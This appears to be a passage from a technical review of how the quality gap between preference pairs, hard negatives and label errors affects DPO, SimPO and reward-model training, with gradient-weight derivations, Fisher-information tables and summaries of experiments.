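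Raising β further did not keep helping. To find out why, Robinson and colleagues replaced the altered copies with true matches, which are other images labelled with the anchor's category. This makes the correction far more accurate. Accuracy then rose steadily with β until it levelled off, although they had not used the labels to remove any negatives. This is good evidence that false negatives, rather than hardness itself, limit how hard the negatives can usefully be. However, true matches also teach the network directly about the categories, so the experiment changed more than the quality of the correction.

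### Filtering and relabelling

In document search, a second model can check the negatives one by one. Qu and colleagues trained a network that converts the question and each passage into points separately, which makes it fast enough to search millions of passages. To check the negatives, they used a *cross-encoder*, a slower and more accurate network that reads a question and a passage together. They kept a passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and used a cut-off of 0.9 for positives. When they checked the selected labels by hand, over 90 per cent were right. The drawback is that the cross-encoder check takes thousands of times as much computation as finding the negatives, according to *Condenser*.

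Estimates of the benefit need care. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports a 12.1 per cent improvement on MS MARCO, but it takes the "before" figure from ANCE and the "after" figure from RocketQA. The two systems also started from different networks, and RocketQA had extra training data.

Moreira and colleagues avoided the second check by using a score they already had. The model that finds the negatives also scores the positive, and they discarded any candidate with at least 95 per cent of the positive's score. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76. They compared this rule with simpler ones by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 728,000 examples and testing it on 15 search tasks. Test scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

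| Rule for choosing negatives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Take the highest-ranked candidates | 51.44 |
| Skip the first ten candidates | 54.66 |
| Skip candidates scoring above 0.7 | 55.81 |
| Stay at least 0.05 below the positive's score | 59.77 |
| Stay below 95% of the positive's score | 60.55 |

The rules that use the positive's score did best, presumably because a score of 0.7 can mean a perfect match for one question and a poor one for another. The 95 per cent rule removed about half of the false negatives, but their rate was still roughly 17 per cent in Natural Questions and 24 per cent in the Stack Exchange data. In tests with a smaller model, accuracy was highest with a 95 per cent limit and fell with higher limits. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which concerns searching images of document pages, uses the same limit.

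A fixed percentage cutoff can keep a false negative that scores 90 per cent of the positive's score and discard a true negative at 97 per cent, which might have been the most instructive one available. Thakur and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini read the passages in every training example to look for false negatives, and had the more expensive GPT-4o check the examples it flagged. For a network with 110 million parameters, the average score on 16 search tasks was 50.8 with the original data, 50.6 after discarding every example that contained a false negative, 51.1 after removing only the false negatives, and 51.5 after relabelling them as positives. For a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the false negatives lowered the score from 50.4 to 50.2, while relabelling them raised it to 51.8.

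Much of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from adding correct positives rather than from removing false negatives. Removal helped far less than in RocketQA, perhaps because 58 per cent of the affected examples contained only one false negative among many true negatives.

The language models made mistakes as well. Three people judged 670 of the negatives, and their agreement with GPT-4o was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One question asked which of two titles was a food magazine, and GPT-4o accepted a passage about a different food magazine as relevant. In another case, the human label was wrong. The question asked when the leading professional ice hockey league began, but the passage marked as relevant gave the founding date of a single team, 1997, while a supposed negative correctly gave 1917. Training on that label would have favoured the wrong answer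 over the right one, as a mislabelled preference pair would.

More recent work keeps the approach but changes how the negatives are judged. *ARHN* (2026) relabels hard negatives with open-source language models. *Reason to Contrast* (2026), on search across text and images, proposes a criterion for choosing negatives that leaves fewer false ones and raises accuracy from 74.0 to 74.7 per cent. The gain is small, but the method used for comparison already filtered its negatives.

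### Four predictions for preference pairs

All of these findings concern negatives that the model scores close to the positive or above it. Applying them to pairs with a narrow quality gap assumes that responses of similar quality also tend to be hard for the model to rank. If that assumption holds, the findings lead to four predictions.

1. Gains level off as the quality gap widens. Going from very narrow gaps to moderate ones should help, because fewer labels will be wrong. Past some point the model already ranks most pairs correctly, their gradient weights are small, and a still wider gap should add little.

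2. Narrow-gap pairs fail mainly through label errors. If this is right, a better judge relabelling the same pairs should recover most of the lost performance, much as filtering did in RocketQA. If narrow-gap pairs still do badly with reliable labels, the cause must lie elsewhere.

3. With clean labels, narrow-gap pairs do better than wide-gap pairs. The best support comes from the runs with true matches, in which accuracy kept rising as Robinson and colleagues made the negatives harder. Entanglement is a reason for doubt, since a language model may find it difficult to raise one response and lower another that shares most of its text, even when the label is right.

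4. The best gap shrinks as the model improves. Pairs that once were hard become easy, just as the supply of semi-hard negatives runs out during training, so the designer has to look for smaller differences. The judge would have to improve too, because smaller differences are harder to label. The evidence for this prediction is weaker than for the others. Robinson and colleagues also tried the reverse, lowering β to zero over the course of training so that the negatives became easier, and accuracy was almost the same as with the best fixed β.

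## How the gap enters the gradient of a preference loss

The first of these predictions assumes that a pair with a wide quality gap gets a small gradient weight. In DPO, the weight depends on the implicit margin, so the quality gap affects it only indirectly.

### The weight of a pair

Let m be a pair's implicit margin. The DPO loss is −log σ(m), and its slope is

d/dm [−log σ(m)] = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m).

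The margin m includes the factor β, and the reference model is frozen, so the gradient for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x)],

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the parameters. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. Since β is the same for every pair, σ(−m) is the pair's gradient weight.

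| Implicit margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

The weight falls gradually, as in InfoNCE, and never reaches zero. It never exceeds 1, so a pair the model ranks badly wrong has at most twice the weight of one it hasn't begun to learn. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate if they left the weight out. Without it, training pushes equally hard on pairs the model ranks wrongly and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

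The model can reach a margin of 3 on long responses by changing each token's probability only slightly. If β is 0.1, the two log-probability ratios must differ by 30. The model could achieve this by raising the chosen response's log-probability by 15 and lowering the rejected one's by 15. If each response has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), the probability of a typical token changes by about 8 per cent.

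The same factor appears in reward-model training, where the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The weight is σ(r_rejected − r_chosen), so the table applies with the difference between the two rewards in place of the implicit margin. The starting point is different, because a reward model is often a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Until that layer has had some training, its scores carry little information about quality, and the reward differences within pairs are mostly chance.

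### Every pair starts at one half

DPO's implicit reward measures only how far the model has moved from its reference, so at the first step every pair has an implicit margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, however wide its quality gap. DPO therefore starts without any easy negatives in the contrastive sense, even if the model already gives a sensible answer a probability of e^−50 and gibberish e^−400. The gibberish would be an extremely easy negative if the loss used these log-probabilities as scores.

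Every pair has the same weight until the model has begun to learn some of them, though the updates can still differ because the bracket in the gradient depends on the two texts. After that, the weight is larger for pairs with insufficient margins than for those the model has already learned well, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*.

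Wide-gap pairs will often be among the first to lose weight. If many rejected responses are off topic, an update on one such pair also raises the margins of the others, and their weights fall together. But a wide gap doesn't guarantee that a pair loses weight early. A medical answer with a lethal dosage is far worse than the correct one, but if few other pairs involve dosages, the pair's margin may stay near 0 and its weight near 0.5. Conversely, the model may quickly learn a narrow-gap pair if the chosen response has a feature that most chosen responses share, such as greater length.

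Even after training, the implicit margin predicts the score margin poorly. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses rated by language models. On held-out pairs, the model ranked 71 per cent correctly, but the correlation between the implicit margin and the score margin was only 0.29. Some of the mismatch must come from errors in the ratings.

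The quality gap can still shape the margins in the long run, through disagreement among the labels. Take a group of pairs that the model cannot tell apart, so that they all have the same margin m, and let a fraction e of them have label errors. Correctly labelled pairs push the margin up with weight σ(−m), and mislabelled ones push it down with weight σ(m). The two forces balance when

(1 − e) · σ(−m) = e · σ(m), which gives m = log[(1 − e)/e].

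With 5 per cent errors, the margin settles at about 2.9, where each mislabelled pair has 19 times the weight of a correct one and the gradients from the two groups cancel. With 27 per cent errors, it settles at about 1. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters will choose the worse response at these same rates when the rewards differ by about 2.9 and 1 respectively, so DPO can recover the quality gap from how often raters disagree.

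This mechanism fails when a single reward model supplies the labels. It always picks the response with the higher score, whether the scores differ by 0.1 or by 10. The labels therefore contain no disagreement, and the model being trained can't learn from them which gaps are narrow and which are wide. Unless something else stops it, training keeps raising the margin on both kinds of pair.

### A loss without a reference model

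The equal start comes from the reference model, and a loss that does without one starts differently. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the implicit reward as β times the average log-probability of a response's tokens. They also subtract a fixed *target margin* γ, the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) log π(y_c | x) − (β/|y_r|) log π(y_r | x) − γ ).

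Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The gradient weight is σ(γ − m), where m is now the difference between these two rewards. This difference need not be zero at the start of training. Suppose β is 2, γ is 1, and the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.8.

| Rejected response | Average log-probability | Implicit margin | Weight at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent falsehood | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.83 |
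| Somewhat weaker answer | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Gibberish | −6.0 | 10.4 | 0.0001 |

DPO would give all three pairs a weight of 0.5. In SimPO, the gibberish is an easy negative from the first step and the fluent falsehood is a hard one, much as in contrastive learning. However, SimPO scores a response by how probable its text is, so a clumsy but correct answer also counts as easy to reject. The model will therefore learn little from pairs where such an answer is labeled worse than a fluent one, whether or not the label is right.

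The fixed target margin γ raises the weight of every pair, but proportionally more for easy pairs, so they keep contributing to the gradient for longer. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the weight at an implicit margin of 0 from 0.50 to 0.73, or by about half, while at a margin of 5 the weight more than doubles, from 0.007 to 0.018.

Meng and colleagues tested the effect on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. They reported win rates corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 15.1 per cent after DPO, 16.8 after SimPO with γ at 0, and 21.5 with the target margin. In a second setup, starting from a version of Mistral already trained to follow instructions, the target margin added only 1.2 points. Raising γ further kept improving the model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs, but the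 win rate rose and then fell. The comparison with DPO is weak evidence about the effect of the different start, because SimPO also corrects for length.

### Comparing the score margin with the implicit margin

Some methods for selecting preference data favour pairs with a large score margin, and others favour pairs with a small implicit margin. The two rules can conflict. If a pair has a large score margin and the model already has a large implicit margin on it, the first rule keeps the pair and the second discards it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the rules in a measure they call *alignment potential*:

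alignment potential = |r(y_c) − r(y_r)| − |r̂(y_c) − r̂(y_r)|,

where r is the score from a reward model and r̂ is the implicit reward. The first term is the size of the score margin and the second the size of the implicit margin. The reasoning comes from the penalised problem behind DPO. At its exact solution, the difference between two implicit rewards equals the difference between the true rewards, so what remains between them is how much the model still has to learn. A pair has high potential if the reward model sees a clear difference where the language model sees almost none.

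A preference pair with a large score margin and a small implicit margin is close to a correctly labelled hard negative in contrastive learning. The large score margin makes a label error less likely, and the small implicit margin keeps the gradient weight near 0.5. Pairs with a small score margin have low potential even if they are hard for the model.

The absolute values matter because reward models make mistakes. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the right one, while the language model favored the right answer by 5.5. Without absolute values, the measure would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times its average for the dataset, and this label error would rank among the most valuable pairs. With absolute values, it is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below its average of about 1.3. When Huang and colleagues took the top tenth of the pairs by each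 measure, GPT-4's judgments matched the labels notably more often in the set chosen with absolute values.

But the formula gives the same low value when the reward model is right and the language model strongly prefers the worse answer. It therefore discards some of the language model's most serious mistakes along with the label errors. The filters for document search had the same problem when they removed every negative that scored close to the positive.

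Before DPO training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit margin is 0 and the measure reduces to the score margin. Huang and colleagues therefore calculated the implicit margin with SimPO's reward. The two terms also lack a common scale, because a reward model's scores have no natural unit and the size of the implicit margin depends on β. The ranking follows only the score margin when β is very small and only the implicit margin when β is very large, so the designer has to tune the balance.

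They tested the measure by training models with SimPO on 40 per cent of a preference dataset, about 24,000 pairs. Selecting the pairs with the highest potential gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate 2.5 points higher for one model and 6.2 points higher for another than selecting pairs at random. It also worked better than selecting the pairs with the largest score margins or the smallest implicit margins.

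A second experiment gave a more mixed result. Huang and colleagues started from 10,000 prompts, had a language model write new ones, generated pairs for them and added the 10,000 with the highest potential. The fairest comparison is with adding 10,000 ordinary prompts from UltraFeedback instead.

| Model and loss | Ordinary extra prompts (%) | Largest score margin (%) | Highest alignment potential (%) |
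|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, DPO | 42.7 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3, SimPO | 35.8 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 2, DPO | 62.6 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 2, SimPO | 66.4 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

Alignment potential came first in all four rows, but it was far ahead of ordinary data only with Llama 3 and SimPO. Its advantage over the score margin ranged from 0.1 to 2.9 points.

Huang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of DPO, always training on the pairs with the largest remaining difference takes fewer than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof uses the true reward, so it doesn't account for label errors, and neither does the sampling argument behind ANCE.

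### Putting the score margin into the loss

A designer with scores can also keep all the pairs and change the loss, for example by giving each pair its own target margin t. The loss becomes −log σ(m − t) and the weight becomes σ(t − m). *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta did this for the reward models behind its Llama 2 chat models. Raters chose one of four labels for the strength of their preference. In the version with the larger margins, t was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure". A higher target means a higher weight at the same margin, so this gives wide-gap pairs more weight relative to narrow-gap ones.

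The reward model's average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5 to 62.9 per cent. It rose from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent on test pairs with the strongest preferences and fell from 54.5 to 54.3 per cent on those with the weakest. The larger margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which could cause trouble in later reinforcement learning.

The term is now mainly of historical interest. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta dropped it from Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished as the data grew, but continued to filter out pairs with similar responses. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that using preference strength has not become standard practice, and that most developers keep only which response won.

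Another way is to change the label itself. An ordinary preference label amounts to a claim that the chosen response is better with probability 1, which under the Bradley–Terry formula would require an infinite difference in reward. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace it with a *soft label*, a probability p that depends on the score margin:

p = σ(γ × score margin), loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

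In this formula, γ is a scaling factor tuned on held-out data. In the paper's example, a difference of 9 points on a ten-point scale gives a p of 0.95, and a difference of 3 points gives about 0.7. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of p − σ(m), which reaches zero when the model's own probability σ(m) equals p. This happens at a margin of about 2.9 for the wide-gap pair and 0.85 for the narrow-gap pair. Above these margins, the weight is negative and training lowers the margin.

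The next table compares the weights under the three losses. For *Llama 2*, the wide-gap pair is labeled "significantly better" and the narrow-gap pair "slightly better". For Kim and colleagues, p is 0.95 for the wide-gap pair and 0.7 for the narrow-gap pair.

| Loss | Wide gap, m = 0 | Narrow gap, m = 0 | Wide gap, m = 3 | Narrow gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
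| Target margins (*Llama 2*) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Soft labels (Kim and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.20 | about 0 | −0.25 |

Target margins and soft labels both make the gradient depend on the score gap from the first step, with wide-gap pairs getting more weight. Target margins keep a wide-gap pair's gradient large long after it would have shrunk in ordinary training, whereas soft labels mainly reduce the gradient of a narrow-gap pair and limit how far the model can separate its two responses.

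Soft labels helped most on noisy data. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences from Reddit, using vote counts as scores and sampling pairs evenly across the range of score margins. On MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10, the model scored 6.84 before preference training. Ordinary DPO lowered that to 6.49, while soft labels raised it to 7.23. With GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback in place of votes, ordinary DPO scored 7.40 and soft labels scored 7.53. The larger gain on Reddit data fits the idea that narrow-gap pairs do harm through label errors, though the two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

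### Margins from the model or from further comparisons

Score margins are not always available. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead set each pair's target from the model's current implicit margin. Their method, γ-PO, gives higher targets to pairs with a large implicit margin and lower targets to pairs with a small or negative one, and a penalty limits how far the targets move from a common value. They show that this has approximately the same effect as softening the labels, most strongly for pairs on which the model is least certain.

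For example, with a common target of 1, a pair at an implicit margin of 0 has a weight of 0.73, and a pair at a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.27. If γ-PO lowers the first pair's target to 0.5 and raises the second's to 1.5, the weights become 0.62 and 0.38. The first, more uncertain pair then has 1.6 times the weight of the second, down from 2.7 times.

γ-PO reduces the influence of pairs that the model finds difficult, and these need not have a narrow quality gap. A fluent but false response that is correctly labelled as worse would get a low target, just as a near-tie would. Reducing the influence of difficult pairs is the opposite of choosing hard negatives, and it makes sense only if many of those pairs have unreliable labels. In Sun and colleagues' tests on four models, adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5.7 points for one model and by 1.1 to 1.9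 points for the others.

Chittepu and colleagues use another kind of label, because people find it hard to give consistent numerical scores. An annotator sees two preference pairs and says which one has the clearer difference between its responses. Training then requires the implicit margin of that stronger pair to exceed the current implicit margin of the weaker one:

loss = −log σ(m_stronger − m_weaker).

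The program limits the weaker pair's margin to between 0 and 10 and treats it as a constant, so only the stronger pair's responses receive a gradient.

The influence of narrow-gap pairs depends on how the designer picks the comparisons. If the comparisons are random, a pair whose gap is wider than 90 per cent of the others will be the stronger one about nine times as often as a pair whose gap is wider than only 10 per cent, so narrow-gap pairs have less influence. Chittepu and colleagues also tried comparing every pair with two weaker ones, so that narrow-gap and wide-gap pairs receive the same number of pushes.

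They used UltraFeedback's score margins to simulate the annotator, and trained other models on the margins directly. One version subtracted the score margin inside the loss, as *Llama 2* does, and another multiplied the whole loss by it. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of plain DPO.

| Training | Held-out pairs ranked correctly (%) | Win rate against plain DPO (%) |
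|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | – |
| Score margin subtracted inside the loss | 71.9 | 61.3 |
| Loss multiplied by score margin | 72.1 | 53.7 |
| Inferred margins, random comparisons | 71.1 | 62.4 |
| Inferred margins, every pair equally often | 80.0 | 57.8 |

Multiplying the loss by the gap also gives wide-gap pairs more weight in the gradient, but that weight still shrinks as the model learns them. A target margin delays the shrinking, which may explain its higher win rate here. For reward models, however, Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work in which multiplying the loss did better.

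When margins were inferred, giving narrow-gap pairs an equal share made the model much better at ranking pairs, but downweighting them made it better at writing answers. The methods ranked in the same order on AlpacaEval 2, with length-corrected win rates of 14.2 per cent for random comparisons, 12.3 for equal shares and 11.7 for plain DPO. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the equal-share model fitted weak, unreliable preferences and so fitted strong ones less well. Consistent with this, most of its gains came on pairs whose two responses raters had scored almost alike. Its accuracy fell on pairs with the widest score margins, where mistakes presumably do the most harm in a written answer.

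## How much a preference label tells at each quality gap

Raters' time is expensive, so a designer wants each label to be as informative as possible. A preference label records which response won but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the designer can calculate how informative a single label is at each quality gap, and the result depends on what the designer wants to learn.

### The information in one label

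*Fisher information* is the usual measure of how much a label helps in estimating an unknown number. If each of n independent labels has information I about that number, the best estimate typically misses by about 1/√(n × I). Doubling the information per label therefore halves the number of labels needed for the same precision.

Take first the quality gap x of one particular pair, which many raters compare. Each rater picks the better response with probability p = σ(x), and the information in one label about x is

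I = p(1 − p).

The vote share changes fastest with the quality gap at a tie, where the slope is 0.25. Near a tie, raising the gap by 0.1 shifts the share by 2.5 percentage points. At a gap of 4, the same increase shifts it by less than 0.2 points, and detecting that shift would take a very large number of votes.

Preference training seldom aims at the gap of one particular pair, though. Most pairs get a single label, and the model has to learn something that also applies to other responses. Suppose each factual error lowers a response's quality by w, and the designer wants to learn w. Two responses that differ by d errors and in nothing else have a quality gap of w × d, and the information in one label about w is

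I = d² p(1 − p).

The factor d² makes labels more informative when the responses differ more. If an estimate of the gap is off by 0.5, the estimate of w is off by 0.5 when the responses differ by one error, but only by 0.125 when they differ by four. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the difference grows, because when raters nearly always agree, it is hard to tell from their labels how strong their preference is. If w is 1, then d equals the gap x, and the information is x²p(1 − p).

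| Quality gap x | Raters who pick the better response (%) | Information about the gap | Information about w | Information about w with 5% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 2.4 | 92 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

A label gives the most information about w at a gap of 2.4, where about 92 per cent of raters agree on the better response. Matching the precision of 100 labels at that gap takes about 220 labels at a gap of 1, or almost 500 at a gap of 6. The most informative number of factual errors depends on w, but the agreement rate at that number is about 92 per cent for any w.

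The last column allows for raters who press the wrong button on 5 per cent of pairs, regardless of the gap. The better response then wins with probability q = 0.05 + 0.9p, and the information becomes x²[0.9p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)]. The peak moves to a gap of about 2. These mistakes remove about a quarter of the information at a gap of 1 and about 96 per cent at a gap of 6. At a gap of 6, only one rater in 400 would deliberately pick the worse response, so nearly all votes for it are mistakes.

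These figures assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same spread for every pair, and that their votes are independent. The designer also needs a rough idea of w beforehand to aim for the right gap. The most important assumption is that the gap widens because the responses differ more in the feature under study. Suppose instead that the responses differ by one factual error, and the designer widens the gap from 1 to 6 by adding gibberish to the worse response. Then d is still 1 but p(1 − p) drops from 0.20 to 0.0025, so the label gives about 1/80 as much information about factual errors.

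### Choosing pairs by their information

Real responses differ in many features at once. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, extend the calculation to that case. They treat the last layer of a reward model as a list of features, and write Δ for the difference between two responses' lists. The information in a set of pairs is then a matrix,

I = Σ p(1 − p) Δ Δᵀ,

with one term for each pair. Their preferred rule, *D-optimal design*, selects the set for which the determinant of this matrix is largest. The determinant is small if all the pairs differ in the same way, and also if the outcomes are too predictable. The rule therefore looks for variety among the features and moderate gaps in reward. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with too wide a gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

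They tested eight ways of selecting pairs on Anthropic's public datasets of helpful and harmless conversations, using responses from three language models. In each round, a selection rule picked between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling from the 22,500 possible pairs for 500 prompts. They then retrained a small reward model and measured how well it ordered 500 new responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier labels into account did best and varied least between runs. Both did better than choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes or those with the largest predicted difference in reward.

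This is fairly good evidence against both extremes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the quality gap, because D-optimal design also increases variety. The labels came from existing reward models, so the experiments leave out human inattention and fatigue. The supply of pairs also seems to matter. When Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, every rule became more efficient, and the rule that selects pairs with uncertain outcomes gained most.

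Simulations of essay marking support the idea that noise changes which pairs are best. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) ranked items from a limited number of comparisons. Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, it was better to choose the comparison expected to separate the items' estimated abilities most clearly, relative to the remaining uncertainty. This method doesn't deliberately look for wide gaps, so the result agrees only loosely with the table.

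### Noise that averages out and errors that do not

Under the Bradley–Terry model, 27 per cent of labels at a quality gap of 1 are errors that mark the worse response as preferred. These errors do less harm than a similar rate of false negatives in document search, because they are part of the expected spread of opinion, and training can recover the gap from that spread. A false negative pushes the network in the wrong direction every time it is used as a negative.

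The minority of votes that go to the worse response supply most of the information about how strong a preference is. At a gap of 2.4, only 8 per cent of votes are for the worse response, but each produces a gradient about 11 times as large as a vote for the better one. Fisher information is the average squared gradient, so these votes contribute 92 per cent of it.

In most preference datasets each pair has only one label, so labels can only be averaged across pairs that the model treats as similar. A model with enough capacity to memorise individual pairs may fit the minority votes instead. But random noise does little harm when each item has enough comparisons. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, replacing 30 per cent of the outcomes with coin tosses had little effect on the ranking at a moderate noise level.

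Systematic errors don't average out when more raters vote. Suppose a preference for length adds 0.5 to the apparent quality of the longer response. A shorter response that is better by 1 still wins, but with 62 per cent of votes instead of 73. A shorter response that is better by 0.3 gets only 45 per cent, and asking more raters makes the wrong result more certain. A bias of this size reverses the majority only when the true gap is below 0.5, so it does the most damage to narrow-gap pairs.

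Random slips fall between these cases. They never reverse the majority, but a model that ignores them will underestimate wide gaps. If 5 per cent of votes are slips, the better response at a gap of 6 wins 94.8 per cent of votes. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that share to a gap of only 2.9.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both noise and possible bias in judgments of legal work. A language model completed 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set through its instructions, and practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons between the levels. They picked the output from the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time and agreed with the majority of other lawyers 66.2 per cent of the time. Pooling the votes on each task gave a ranking whose average correlation with the intended order was 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match. Each pair of levels on each task received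 about 17 votes, and if 17 independent votes are each right 67 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time.

Pooling the lawyers' votes could not remove a bias they shared. The better outputs were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected another 300 comparisons with the length difference reversed. They estimated that length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Thorough legal analysis takes more words, so some of this effect may reflect sound judgment, but a reward model trained on such votes would still learn to reward length.

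Prediction 2 was that narrow-gap pairs fail mainly because they are mislabeled, and that a better judge would correct the labels. If the errors are random, adding more raters of the same kind would also correct them. If the raters share a bias, the designer needs a judge without that bias, or quality gaps wide enough to outweigh it.

### How often people disagree

Studies of disagreement have to sort pairs by a proxy for the quality gap, such as how strongly raters say they prefer one response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own questions, only one of which used stored facts about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 17 of the 29 cases (59 per cent) where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of the 46 (74 per cent) where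 they had called it much better.

These agreement rates can be converted into rough quality gaps. If a person picks the better response with probability p on each occasion, their two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 59 per cent corresponds to a p of 0.71 and a gap of about 0.9, and agreement of 74 per cent to a p of 0.85 and a gap of about 1.7. By this estimate, even the pairs with strong preferences had a smaller gap than the best one in the table. The sample is tiny, though, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The estimate also assumes that nobody changed a preference into a tie.

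Much of the disagreement is about whether there is a meaningful gap. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese with an automated judge on 292 verdicts, with ties allowed. The speakers and the judge differed on 67. In 47 of these, they disagreed about whether the gap was wide enough for a clear win, and in the other 20 they chose opposite winners. If a designer forces a choice, many cases of the first kind get nearly random labels.

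Disagreement may also depend on how good the responses are. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 with a detailed marking guide. They agreed most often on the worst responses and progressively less often on better ones. If this holds generally, two excellent answers will get less reliable labels than two poor ones with the same quality gap, whereas Bradley–Terry assumes that judgments are equally noisy at every quality level. Labelling would also get harder as the model improves and more of its responses are good.

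### Replacing many votes with one label

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, examined how reliability changes with the score margin. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's conversations, used it to score 512 of the training pairs, sorted these into fifths by score margin, and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. In the fifth with the narrowest margins, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40 per cent of pairs and agreed with the original human label less than half the time. In the fifth with the widest margins, it gave the same verdict every time on more than half of the pairs and agreed with the human label 83 per cent of the time.

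Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer wide gaps. They compare the ordinary loss with an ideal one that uses a soft label, the fraction p of raters who prefer the chosen response. If m is the difference between the two rewards under the model, the two losses differ by

(1 − p) × m.

They square this error, average it over the dataset, and conclude that it is smallest when the gaps are wide and similar to one another. But the derivation averages (1 − p)² and m² separately and multiplies the results, which is valid only if the two are uncorrelated. They define p as σ(m), so 1 − p falls as m rises. For a single pair, the error is 0 at a tie, rises to 0.28 when m is 1.3, and falls to 0.07 when m is 4. The argument therefore supports choosing wide gaps over moderate ones, but not over ties, where the loss is log 2 whichever response wins.

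A small error in the loss is a poor sign that a label is useful. If the label is a random draw from the raters' votes and the model already has the right gap, the loss varies around its ideal value with variance x²p(1 − p). This variance equals the information about w in the earlier table, so the pairs with the noisiest loss are also the most informative.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. Lin and colleagues kept 40 to 100 per cent of the data, choosing pairs either at random or by widest score margin first. They trained a reward model on each subset, used it for reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. They also ran the experiment with DPO. The table gives the win rates.

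| Model and method | All pairs (%) | Best random subset (%) | Best subset by score margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 |

Removing narrow-gap pairs helped every model, although choosing the best subset size after seeing the results makes both kinds of subset look better than they should. The best proportion to keep was between 40 and 60 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that overly strict filtering leaves data so uniform that the reward model learns an oversimplified preference. Their explanation is plausible, and the fall in information beyond a gap of 2.4 could also contribute.

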